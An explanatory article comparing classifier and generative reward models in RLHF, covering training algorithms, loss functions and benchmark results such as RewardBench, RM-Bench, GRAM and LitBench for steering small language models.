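# Classifier and Generative Reward Models in RLHF, and How Well Each Steers a Small Language Model

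## How a classifier and a language model each turn text into a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own answers. The model answers a set of prompts, a second model called the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The reward model is used in place of human raters, who would be far too slow and costly to score every answer in a training run. Developers usually train it on a smaller set of comparisons that people made beforehand.

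Reward models come in two broad kinds. A classifier reward model outputs a number directly, either the probability of a label such as "positive" or a score with no fixed scale. Many papers call this kind discriminative or scalar. A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgement as text, for instance "Answer A is better", and a further step turns that text into a reward. In published experiments the classifiers are often small and the generative models often large, though neither has to be. Which kind trains the better language model is an open question. It matters especially to anybody training a small model, who can choose between a classifier that needs little compute and outputs a number directly, and a much larger model that may judge meaning better.

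### The training loop

RLHF papers call the language model being trained the generator or the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever maps a situation to an action. Here the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how RLHF differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward comes from a model that developers trained and can alter, whereas a game-playing program gets its reward from the rules of the game. An answer has no effect on which prompt comes next, whereas each move in a game changes the position. The policy also receives a single reward for the whole answer.

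In each round of training, the system draws a prompt $x$ from a dataset. The policy samples one or more answers $y$, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. The reward model assigns each answer a reward $r(x,y)$. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters, and the next round starts from the updated policy. Answers sampled from the current policy are called on-policy answers. They change as training goes on, so the reward model may have to score text quite unlike anything in its own training data.

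The quantity that training tries to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and answers from the policy $\pi_\theta$. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy made before this stage began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

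The penalty for a single answer is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of the trained policy's probability for it divided by the frozen copy's. If the policy is about 148 times as likely as the frozen copy to write an answer, the logarithm is about 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.5 from its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

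Lambert describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose recipe much early RLHF work followed. OpenAI first tuned a pretrained model on roughly 10,000 example answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, then ran the loop above on 31,000 prompts.

### Classifier reward models

The simplest classifier reward is a model already trained for another purpose. An encoder, such as BERT or its successor RoBERTa, is a language model that processes a whole text at once, using the words on both sides of each position, and produces an internal representation of it. With a small output layer added, an encoder can sort texts into categories and assign a probability to each category. The probability of one category can then serve directly as the reward.

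In *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, a tutorial from Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library, the smallest GPT-2 model continues the opening of a real film review, and a BERT sentiment classifier rewards positive continuations. Rafailov and colleagues used a larger version of this set-up as a controlled experiment. According to the paper's appendix, the policy was GPT-2-large, the reward model was a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier, and the prompts were review openings of two to eight tokens. They chose these larger models because the default ones wrote poor text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. The classifier also defines success in this experiment, so the reward matches the true objective exactly. This is convenient for testing algorithms, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the reward model only approximates what people want.

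An encoder can score broader qualities than sentiment. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trains with PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter encoder that rates a long answer from 0 to 1, and uses the rating directly as the reward.

The more common classifier in RLHF is built from a language model. In the standard construction, which Lambert describes, developers take the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt and answer, and add one linear layer that turns this list of numbers into a single score, $r(x,y)$. The model then outputs this score instead of text.

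To train the score, developers need data on which answers are better, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It takes the probability that a rater picks one answer over another to depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

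Here $y_c$ is the answer that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 1.8 and the rejected answer 0.6, the difference is 1.2, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.2) \approx 0.77$, and the loss is $-\log 0.77 \approx 0.26$. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.23 and the loss 1.46, and the training step would change the two scores much more. If the chosen answer scored 4 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be about 0.02, and training on the pair would barely change the model.

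Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these figures. So a raw score of 1.8 means nothing by itself, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not on a common scale. This does not harm training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy under the RLHF objective unchanged. That policy depends on the reward model only through the differences between its scores for answers to the same prompt.

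When a task has right and wrong answers, developers don't need comparisons. In mathematics, they usually label each solution correct or incorrect and train the classifier to output the probability that a solution is correct (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, *Generative Verifiers*, 2024).

Neither form has a fixed size. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) lists reward models ranging from the OpenAssistant project's 435-million-parameter encoder to Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a seven-billion-parameter language model with a score output.

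### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps the ability to write text. The version that takes the least effort is a prompted judge, commonly called LLM-as-a-judge, which is a general language model given instructions for judging but not trained for it. Lambert reprints an influential template from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It presents a user's question and two answers, asks for a comparison with a short explanation, and requires a final verdict in a fixed format of A, B, or C for a tie. Several lines are meant to prevent known faults, including "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation."

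Developers can also train a language model to judge. An answer-only judge writes its verdict and nothing else. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, give the usual recipe. The input is one string $s$ holding the instructions, the prompt and both answers, and training raises the probability of the correct letter as the next token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\phi(w = \mathrm{A} \mid s)$$

when A is the better answer, and likewise for B. This is how language models learn to predict any other text. A version for single answers exists too. Zhang and colleagues show the model one solution to a problem, ask whether it is correct, and train it on the token "Yes" or "No".

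The loss for an answer-only judge is similar to the Bradley-Terry loss. Write $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for the model's raw outputs for the two letters. If only those two letters are possible, the probability of A is $\sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$, the same function of a difference as in Bradley-Terry. Wang and colleagues use this identity in *GRAM* to argue that both kinds of training teach a model to rank pairs. But a classifier scores each answer separately, while a judge computes both outputs from a string that contains both answers. Separate scores always produce a consistent ranking, whereas a judge can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, and its verdict can flip when the two answers trade places.

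A reasoning judge writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to imitate worked-out checks that ended in the right "Yes" or "No". For the grade-school mathematics data, another language model wrote the checks. Keeping only those with a correct verdict was a weak filter, since a guess is right half the time, so the researchers also gave that model a correct solution to compare against.

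Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained reasoning judges without giving them model analyses to copy. The judges wrote several analyses of each pair of stories, and reinforcement learning favoured those that led to the correct verdict. The study counted a verdict as correct if it matched that of its reference evaluator, a 32-billion-parameter answer-only judge trained on Reddit votes.

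### From text to a number

Most training algorithms need a number for every answer, so researchers use several methods to convert verdicts in words into numbers.

The first method, used by Zhang and colleagues, takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. A language model computes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before it outputs either one, so a confident "Yes" might score 0.97 and a doubtful one 0.55. When the model writes an analysis before its verdict, the score also depends on which analysis it happened to write, so they sample several analyses (32 in most of their experiments) and average the resulting probabilities.

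More directly, the judge can write a grade as part of its text, and a program then extracts it. *IPO* (2025) describes this as the method of Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which a language model gives each answer up to five points.

A judge that compares pairs of answers needs a second answer to score a new one against. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues use a language model to write a reference answer to the prompt, and define the reward of a new answer as the probability that it beats the reference. They run the comparison in both orders and average the two probabilities to cancel out any preference for first or second place. If the judge gives the new answer a 0.7 chance of winning when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the reward is 0.65. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common variant in which the reference is the answer the current policy produces by taking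 its most likely token at every step, though the paper's own method builds rewards from rankings.

### What the training algorithm does with the number

Three algorithms account for most of the experiments on this subject, and they treat the reward differently.

As Lambert explains, proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network, the value model, to predict the reward that an unfinished answer will earn. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also clips the update, so a batch of data stops pushing a token's probability once that probability has moved by a set proportion in the desired direction. The usual implementation subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token.

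Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group supplies the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO stretches a narrow spread of rewards to a standard width. For example, four answers with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.25, so their advantages are roughly 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. Shrinking every gap to a tenth of its size gives rewards of 0.54, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47, but exactly the same advantages. This is useful if the narrow spread reflects real differences in quality, but if it is mostly noise in the reward model, GRPO pushes the policy at full strength in a random direction. GRPO keeps the clipping from PPO and normally puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

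Online direct preference optimization (online DPO) needs no number at all. In the version that Raychev and colleagues use, the policy writes two answers, the judge compares them in both orders, and the trainer throws the pair away if the two verdicts cancel out. For the pairs that remain, with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

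This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own log-probability ratios in place of the reward scores. The frozen copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the formula serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. The algorithm uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the gap between them, so a reward model with finely graded scores loses much of its advantage over a judge that outputs only "A" or "B".

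### Signal clarity, contextual understanding and weak policies

The case for small classifiers and the case for large judges rest on different virtues, and it helps to have names for them.

Signal clarity is how consistently, and by how wide a margin, a reward separates the answers a policy produces. A sentiment classifier gives a clear signal about two continuations of a film review if it scores one at 0.95 and the other at 0.10 every time. A reasoning judge whose verdict changes each time it is sampled gives a less clear signal, unless averaging makes it stable. Clarity depends on the policy as much as on the reward model, because the same classifier doesn't help choose between two continuations if it scores them at 0.02 and 0.03. Researchers often measure the margin as reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards across one policy's answers to one prompt.

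Contextual understanding is the ability to judge an answer by its meaning in context rather than by surface features. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month. He replaces it with Netflix for 10 dollars and two other services that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for buying those two together. The solution under review overlooks the word "each", prices the pair at 8 dollars, and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars. The correct figures are 16 and 34 dollars. A classifier gave this fluent but wrong solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A reasoning judge that checked it line by line gave it an average of 0.0015 over many attempts. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it shows the kind of mistake a classifier can make but not how often classifiers make it.

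The classifier's score in that example was nearly as decisive as possible, but a decisive reward can still be wrong. A reward can also be right on average but vary too much for a policy to learn much from it.

A weak policy is one that rarely produces a good answer to the prompts it trains on, usually because it is small or has had little training. If a policy solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries, and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, about 96% of the groups will contain no correct answer. Even a flawless checker gives every answer in those groups a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The same policy can be weak on some prompts and not on others. GPT-2 is small by current standards and very poor at competition mathematics, but continuing a film review in a cheerful tone takes little skill, and some of its continuations will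 be cheerful from the start.

### Three comparisons in one

A comparison between a classifier and a large generative model usually varies the type of output, the size of the reward model and how it learned to judge, all at once. None of these determines the others, as the examples below show.

| Reward model | Output | Parameters | How it learned to judge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model | Score | 0.4 billion | Preference data | *Preference learning in shades of gray* |
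| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Score | 7 billion | Preference data | *Preference learning in shades of gray* |
| TinyRM | One-word verdict | 0.15 or 0.4 billion | Preference pairs | Pan |
| Answer-only judges | One-letter verdict | 0.6 to 14 billion | Imitation of correct verdicts | Raychev and colleagues |
| Reasoning judges | Analysis, then verdict | 0.6 to 14 billion | Reinforcement learning on correct verdicts | Raychev and colleagues |
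| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Written verdict | Not public | No training for this task, only a prompt | Pan |

Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, built TinyRM from ModernBERT, a recent encoder of the type that normally gets a classification layer. Pan tried such a layer first and got poor results. Pan got better results by showing the encoder both answers followed by a sentence with a blank, "The better option is choice …", and training it to fill in the blank. TinyRM has the architecture and size of a small classifier but the output of an answer-only judge, so a generative reward model doesn't have to be large.

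If a small model trained with a prompted frontier model as judge turns out better than the same model trained with a RoBERTa classifier, the gain might come from the judge's written verdict. It might equally come from the judge being hundreds of times bigger, or from the classifier having learned from a narrow set of labels that fitted the task badly. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, if size explains the gain, a large classifier would do as well without writing anything.

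Some studies hold more of this fixed. Wang and colleagues in *RRC* trained a classifier and a generative reward model from the same three-billion-parameter language model on the same preference data. Raychev and colleagues compared answer-only and reasoning judges from one model family at five matched sizes, but they trained the answer-only judges by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The researchers say that they are comparing two practical training pipelines, not isolating the effect of reasoning. Even the cleanest design cannot fully separate the effect of output from the effect of training, because a score layer and a verdict token need different loss functions.

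## Accuracy tests on fixed pairs of answers

Comparing reward models takes the least compute when it involves no policy. Researchers run each reward model on prompts whose answers are already labeled better or worse. The share of its rankings that match the labels is the model's static accuracy. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used test of this kind. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing earns 50%.

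### Building and scoring a benchmark

Early benchmarks often paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style. *IsoVRBench* (2026) measures this effect on video benchmarks, where a predictor given only the identities of the two generators matched 74% to 78% of the human preferences.

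Liu and colleagues therefore had one model, GPT-4o, write both answers for most of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts. For chat questions, it inserted factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept a right one and a wrong one. Each answer appears in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

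For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This gave 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists a further 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed afresh each time would score about 25%, while a classifier with random scores would get 50% because its scores don't depend on the order.

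*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of the six domains, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. These five domains are factuality, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, and focus, which means staying on the user's topic. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Here a reward model earns credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between correct and wrong answers wider than the gaps among the correct ones.

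The four-answer format is awkward for judges that compare two answers at a time. *CE-RM* (2026) treats these judges as incompatible with the benchmark and gives them no score. In *RM-OPD* (2026), the judge compares the correct answer with each of the other three and must get all three comparisons right. A judge with an independent 90% chance of getting each comparison right would score only 73%. Malik and colleagues let generative models either pick the best of the four or rate each one separately, and report whichever works better. Generative models' scores may therefore not be comparable across papers.

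### Scores for both kinds of model

These are RewardBench 2 scores, in percent, from Malik and colleagues:

| Reward model | Kind | Maths | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
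| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 77.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 | 72.9 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

An eight-billion-parameter classifier has the best average. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats it by 12 points on mathematics but trails it by 18 on focus and 9 on safety. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar split for a judge that works from written criteria. Across three benchmarks, the Skywork classifier averaged 90.3% and the judge 87.2%. On RewardBench 2, the judge scored higher than the classifier on precise instructions (81.9% to 64.1%) but lower on safety (72.4% to 96.7%).

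Whether a classifier or a generative judge scores highest on RM-Bench depends on which classifiers are compared. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 75.7% for their own eight-billion-parameter judge, 72.5% for GPT-4o, and 68.3% for the best classifier they list. They leave out the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for that series, including 92.8% for the version built on Llama 3.1 8B and 96.0% for the same version trained on 40 million preference pairs. The latter scores about 20 points higher than Chen, Zhao and colleagues' judge.

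JudgeBench was hard for both kinds of reward model when it appeared. Tan and colleagues found that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. The 2025 review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports accuracies of 59% to 64% for the reward models in that first evaluation.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of reward model on answers that often run to thousands of tokens. A three-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scored highest at 74.9%, followed closely by GPT-4.1 at 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4%. On the mathematical reasoning part, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, while most classifiers scored around 70%.

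The generative models got those results by choosing the best answer from a set. When Huang and colleagues had them grade each answer separately, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 53.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 69.2% to 36.7%. The models often gave several answers the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Ties also matter in GRPO training, because a group of equal rewards gives the policy no learning signal. Using the probability of a verdict token as the score, as Zhang and colleagues do, largely avoids ties.

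The prompted judges in all these comparisons date from 2024 and 2025. Newer general models may well do better, so the lead in these tables is weak evidence that classifiers would beat the best judge available now.

### GRAM: the same data for both kinds

The leaderboards compare reward models that differ in size, base model and training data. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier and an answer-only judge from the same language model, on the same 400,000 comparisons from the public Unified-Feedback collection. They tested both on 1,000 held-out comparisons from that collection, which resemble the training data, and on two unfamiliar sets, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They ran the experiment with two Llama models, one with eight billion parameters and one with three billion.

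| Reward model | Familiar, 8B | RewardBench, 8B | HHH, 8B | Familiar, 3B | RewardBench, 3B | HHH, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Regularised classifier | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Answer-only judge | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

On familiar data, the plain classifier beat the plain judge by 2.5 points at the larger size and 3.0 at the smaller. On RewardBench, the judge won by 5.9 and 6.0 points. A gap of 2.5 points on 1,000 pairs could be due to chance, although a similar gap appeared at both sizes. The RewardBench gap, on about 3,000 pairs, is too large to be due to chance.

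Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable model overfits to the classifier's loss because the loss is such a direct signal. The judge has to process instructions and two answers in one string, and they think this noisier task pushes it towards more general rules. This is a hypothesis, and other explanations are possible. Having the two answers side by side may itself help the judge. Results from the regularised classifier, which still outputs a number but is also trained to write answers, point to another explanation. At eight billion parameters, this method closed more than half of the gap on RewardBench, which suggests that some of the judge's advantage comes from preserving what the language model had already learned. At three billion parameters, the same method made the classifier worse.

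GRAM itself is an answer-only judge with two additions. Before it gets any preference labels, it learns to write both answers of a pair when given the prompt. It then trains on the labels with label smoothing, which sets the target at 90% for the correct letter and 10% for the other. In the notation used earlier for the two letters' raw outputs, Wang and colleagues show that the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B), \qquad \epsilon = 0.1$$

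The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second penalises a wide gap. The loss is lowest when the judge gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. GRAM scored 3.9 points lower on RewardBench without the first stage. Removing the smoothing lowered the three-billion-parameter version's score by 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models in PPO, with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with those of a baseline system. The policy won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO, 5.3% after training with the regularised classifier, 6.8% with the plain judge and 12.6% with GRAM. After a correction for answer length, the figures were 3.1%, 4.1%, 5.8% and 11.1%. Both generative models led to higher win rates than the classifier, but the difference between the classifier and the plain judge was small compared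 with the gain from GRAM's extra training. The generative models also rewarded an answer for beating the policy's own most likely answer, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this relative reward helps PPO by itself. These win rates don't include a plain classifier, but the matched three-billion-parameter comparison in *RRC* does.

Huang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about generalisation. They built 30,000 training pairs, sorted them into four groups by length, and trained both kinds of model on each group. The classifiers scored about the same on long answers whichever group they were trained on. The generative models did better after training on longer text, and those built on Qwen did much better than those built on Llama. *GRAM* tests generalisation to new sources and subjects, while Huang and colleagues test generalisation to different lengths, so a developer can't assume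 that either kind of model generalises better in every respect.

### The 2024 papers that started this line of work

Two papers from 2024 argued for generative reward models. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues used best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N solutions and a reward model picks one. Selection by their reasoning judge raised the share of string-manipulation puzzles solved from 5% to 45.3%, and the share of grade-school word problems solved in the GSM8K dataset from 73% to 93.4%. A judge trained only on grade-school problems raised the share solved in MATH, a set of competition problems, from 28% to 44.6%. The judge outperformed a classifier that ranked the same solutions.

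In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used models based on Llama 3.1 8B to judge preferences rather than check solutions. They trained their best judge with DPO on analyses it had written itself, making those that led to the right verdict more likely than those that led to the wrong one. After training on UltraFeedback, a set of 61,000 general comparisons, the classifier, the answer-only judge and this reasoning judge all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% and the answer-only judge 78.9%, both higher than the classifier.

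The contrast was sharper after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from that dataset, the classifier and the answer-only judge scored about 94%, and the reasoning judge scored 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the classifier fell below chance, the answer-only judge scored 70.8%, and the reasoning judge scored 87.2%. The Llama model scored 76.6% with only a prompt and no further training.

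Those scores are now out of date. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned their models to the older test. Training methods have also changed. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter judge that writes its own criteria and scores 87.2% on RewardBench. Classifiers improved even more, and Huang and colleagues report 93.1% for a Skywork classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B.

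### Very small encoders and creative writing

Pan's TinyRM tests how far size can shrink. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, one specialist per domain | 0.4 billion each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| TinyRM, one model for all domains | 0.4 billion | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa classifier | 0.4 billion | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 |
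| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 |

The 400-million-parameter TinyRM specialist matched a classifier 175 times its size on reasoning and came within four points of it on safety, but trailed it by eleven points on open conversation. Pan suspects that larger models do better on conversation because they have already trained on conversations, and one pass over a set of conversations did raise TinyRM's chat score to 83.9%.

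The top row combines three separate models, and a single encoder trained on everything did much worse. Pan also acknowledges that TinyRM's scores are not directly comparable with official RewardBench scores, because TinyRM sees both answers at once. The result is useful mainly to developers who need a reward for one narrow task.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) instead used story writing, a task with no correct answers. They collected stories from a Reddit writing forum and used readers' upvotes as labels. To keep the labels fair, they paired stories only when the more popular one had appeared later, and balanced the pairs so that the longer story won half the time. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs.

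The best trained classifier and the best answer-only judge, which gives only a verdict, both matched readers 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, scored 73%, and small open models that were only prompted scored 56% to 60%. Answer-only judges with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Judges trained to reason by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations scored 72%, six points below the answer-only judges.

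### Contextual understanding on hard cases

Advocates of large generative judges argue that they respond to what an answer means. The best-studied test of this uses fluent but wrong answers, and classifiers have failed it many times. Liu and colleagues gave one classifier a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, which scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66.

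A judge that reasons can catch such errors, but less reliably than the streaming-bill example in the previous section suggests. Zhang and colleagues also show an algebra solution that gives a line's intercept as −23/2 instead of −13. The classifier gave the solution a 0.827 probability of being correct. In the analysis they print, the reasoning judge found the mistake, but the probability it gave averaged 0.438 over many analyses, so it must have missed or doubted the mistake in many of the others.

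Surface features also mislead generative judges. Mahan and colleagues gave an untrained Llama judge a prompt asking for the names of two ocean species, along with one answer that named two animals and another that named three. The judge wrote a long analysis and chose the answer with three because it had more detail. After training, the same model chose correctly. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less likely to detect a planted error as answers grew longer, especially if the error was in the middle. The Skywork classifier they tested was less affected by length, though it was best at detecting errors near the end.

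RM-Bench's hard comparisons test this across many prompts by pairing each correct answer with a wrong one written in a more impressive style. In 2024 a leading Skywork classifier got 46.6% of them right, worse than guessing. The Llama-based classifier in the V2 series gets 86.5%, and the version trained on 40 million pairs gets 93.5%. A model that outputs a number can evidently still rank substance above style.

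A judge's written analysis is also weak evidence that it understood the answers. Chen and colleagues trained a judge that gives its reasons first, by comparing two answers on several criteria, and then gives an overall verdict. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When they also rewarded correct judgements on the criteria and guided its choice of criteria, its accuracy reached 76.7% on verdicts and 65.8% on criteria.

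Sarcasm and negation are the other obvious tests. "Oh great, another sequel" uses a positive word to express a negative opinion. RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench have no category for either, so their scores don't show whether large judges handle them better. The closest they come is RewardBench 2's set of precise instructions, which includes prohibitions such as not using a certain letter. Neither kind of model consistently scores higher on that set, and spotting a forbidden letter takes little understanding of meaning.

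### Text output, size, pretraining or reasoning

Giving the verdict as text, without written reasoning, seems to add a few points of accuracy at most, and not reliably. It added about six points on unfamiliar data in *GRAM* and none in *LitBench*, while Huang and colleagues found that classifiers generalised better. After training on UltraInteract, Mahan and colleagues' answer-only judge did worse on new reasoning questions than the same model with no training.

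Reasoning makes a larger difference where a judge can check an answer step by step. Mahan and colleagues' reasoning judge scored 16 points higher than their answer-only judge, with the same base model and dataset. Some of that gain came from extra computation, because they took a majority vote over 32 analyses, which added 4.9 points on RewardBench in that experiment. The loss from reasoning in *LitBench* may be due to the subject or to the training method. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback when trained to imitate GPT-4's analyses, and 67% to 69% when trained to imitate its own.

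Within a model family, size improves accuracy. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, classifiers built on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters average 74.4%, 78.7%, 81.6% and 82.6% on RM-Bench. But the base model can matter more than size, since the eight-billion-parameter Llama version scores ten points higher than the Qwen3 version of the same size. Similarly, among the classifiers Malik and colleagues trained, those built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models on mathematics.

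Training data matters about as much. In *Patterning in Practice*, a nine-billion-parameter classifier trained on a different Skywork dataset averaged 66.9% on RM-Bench, below the 0.6-billion-parameter model in the V2 series. Fein and colleagues trained a small classifier on 395,000 story pairs without filtering them for timing and length. Its accuracy levelled off at 65%, even though the unfiltered set was nine times as large as their filtered one. Training data is a better basis for choosing a reward model than whether the model writes its verdict in words.

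### What fixed pairs leave out

The answers in these benchmarks come mostly from capable models such as GPT-4o. A small policy writes different answers, which often have several faults at once and change during training. A reward model that can detect one wrong word in a polished paragraph may be no use for ranking two rambling ones.

Static accuracy also does not measure margins, the gaps between the scores of correct and wrong answers. If one reward model scores every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong one 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, both have perfect accuracy, but the first produces much higher reward variance. The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 is a partial exception because it compares gaps between scores, but it has only 102 prompts, and its answers were not written by a policy in training.

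Researchers before Raychev and colleagues had distinguished a reward model's static accuracy from the quality of the policy trained with it, and Malik and colleagues measured how far the two diverge. RewardBench 2 scores predict the results of best-of-N selection well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models when each picked the best of 16 answers.

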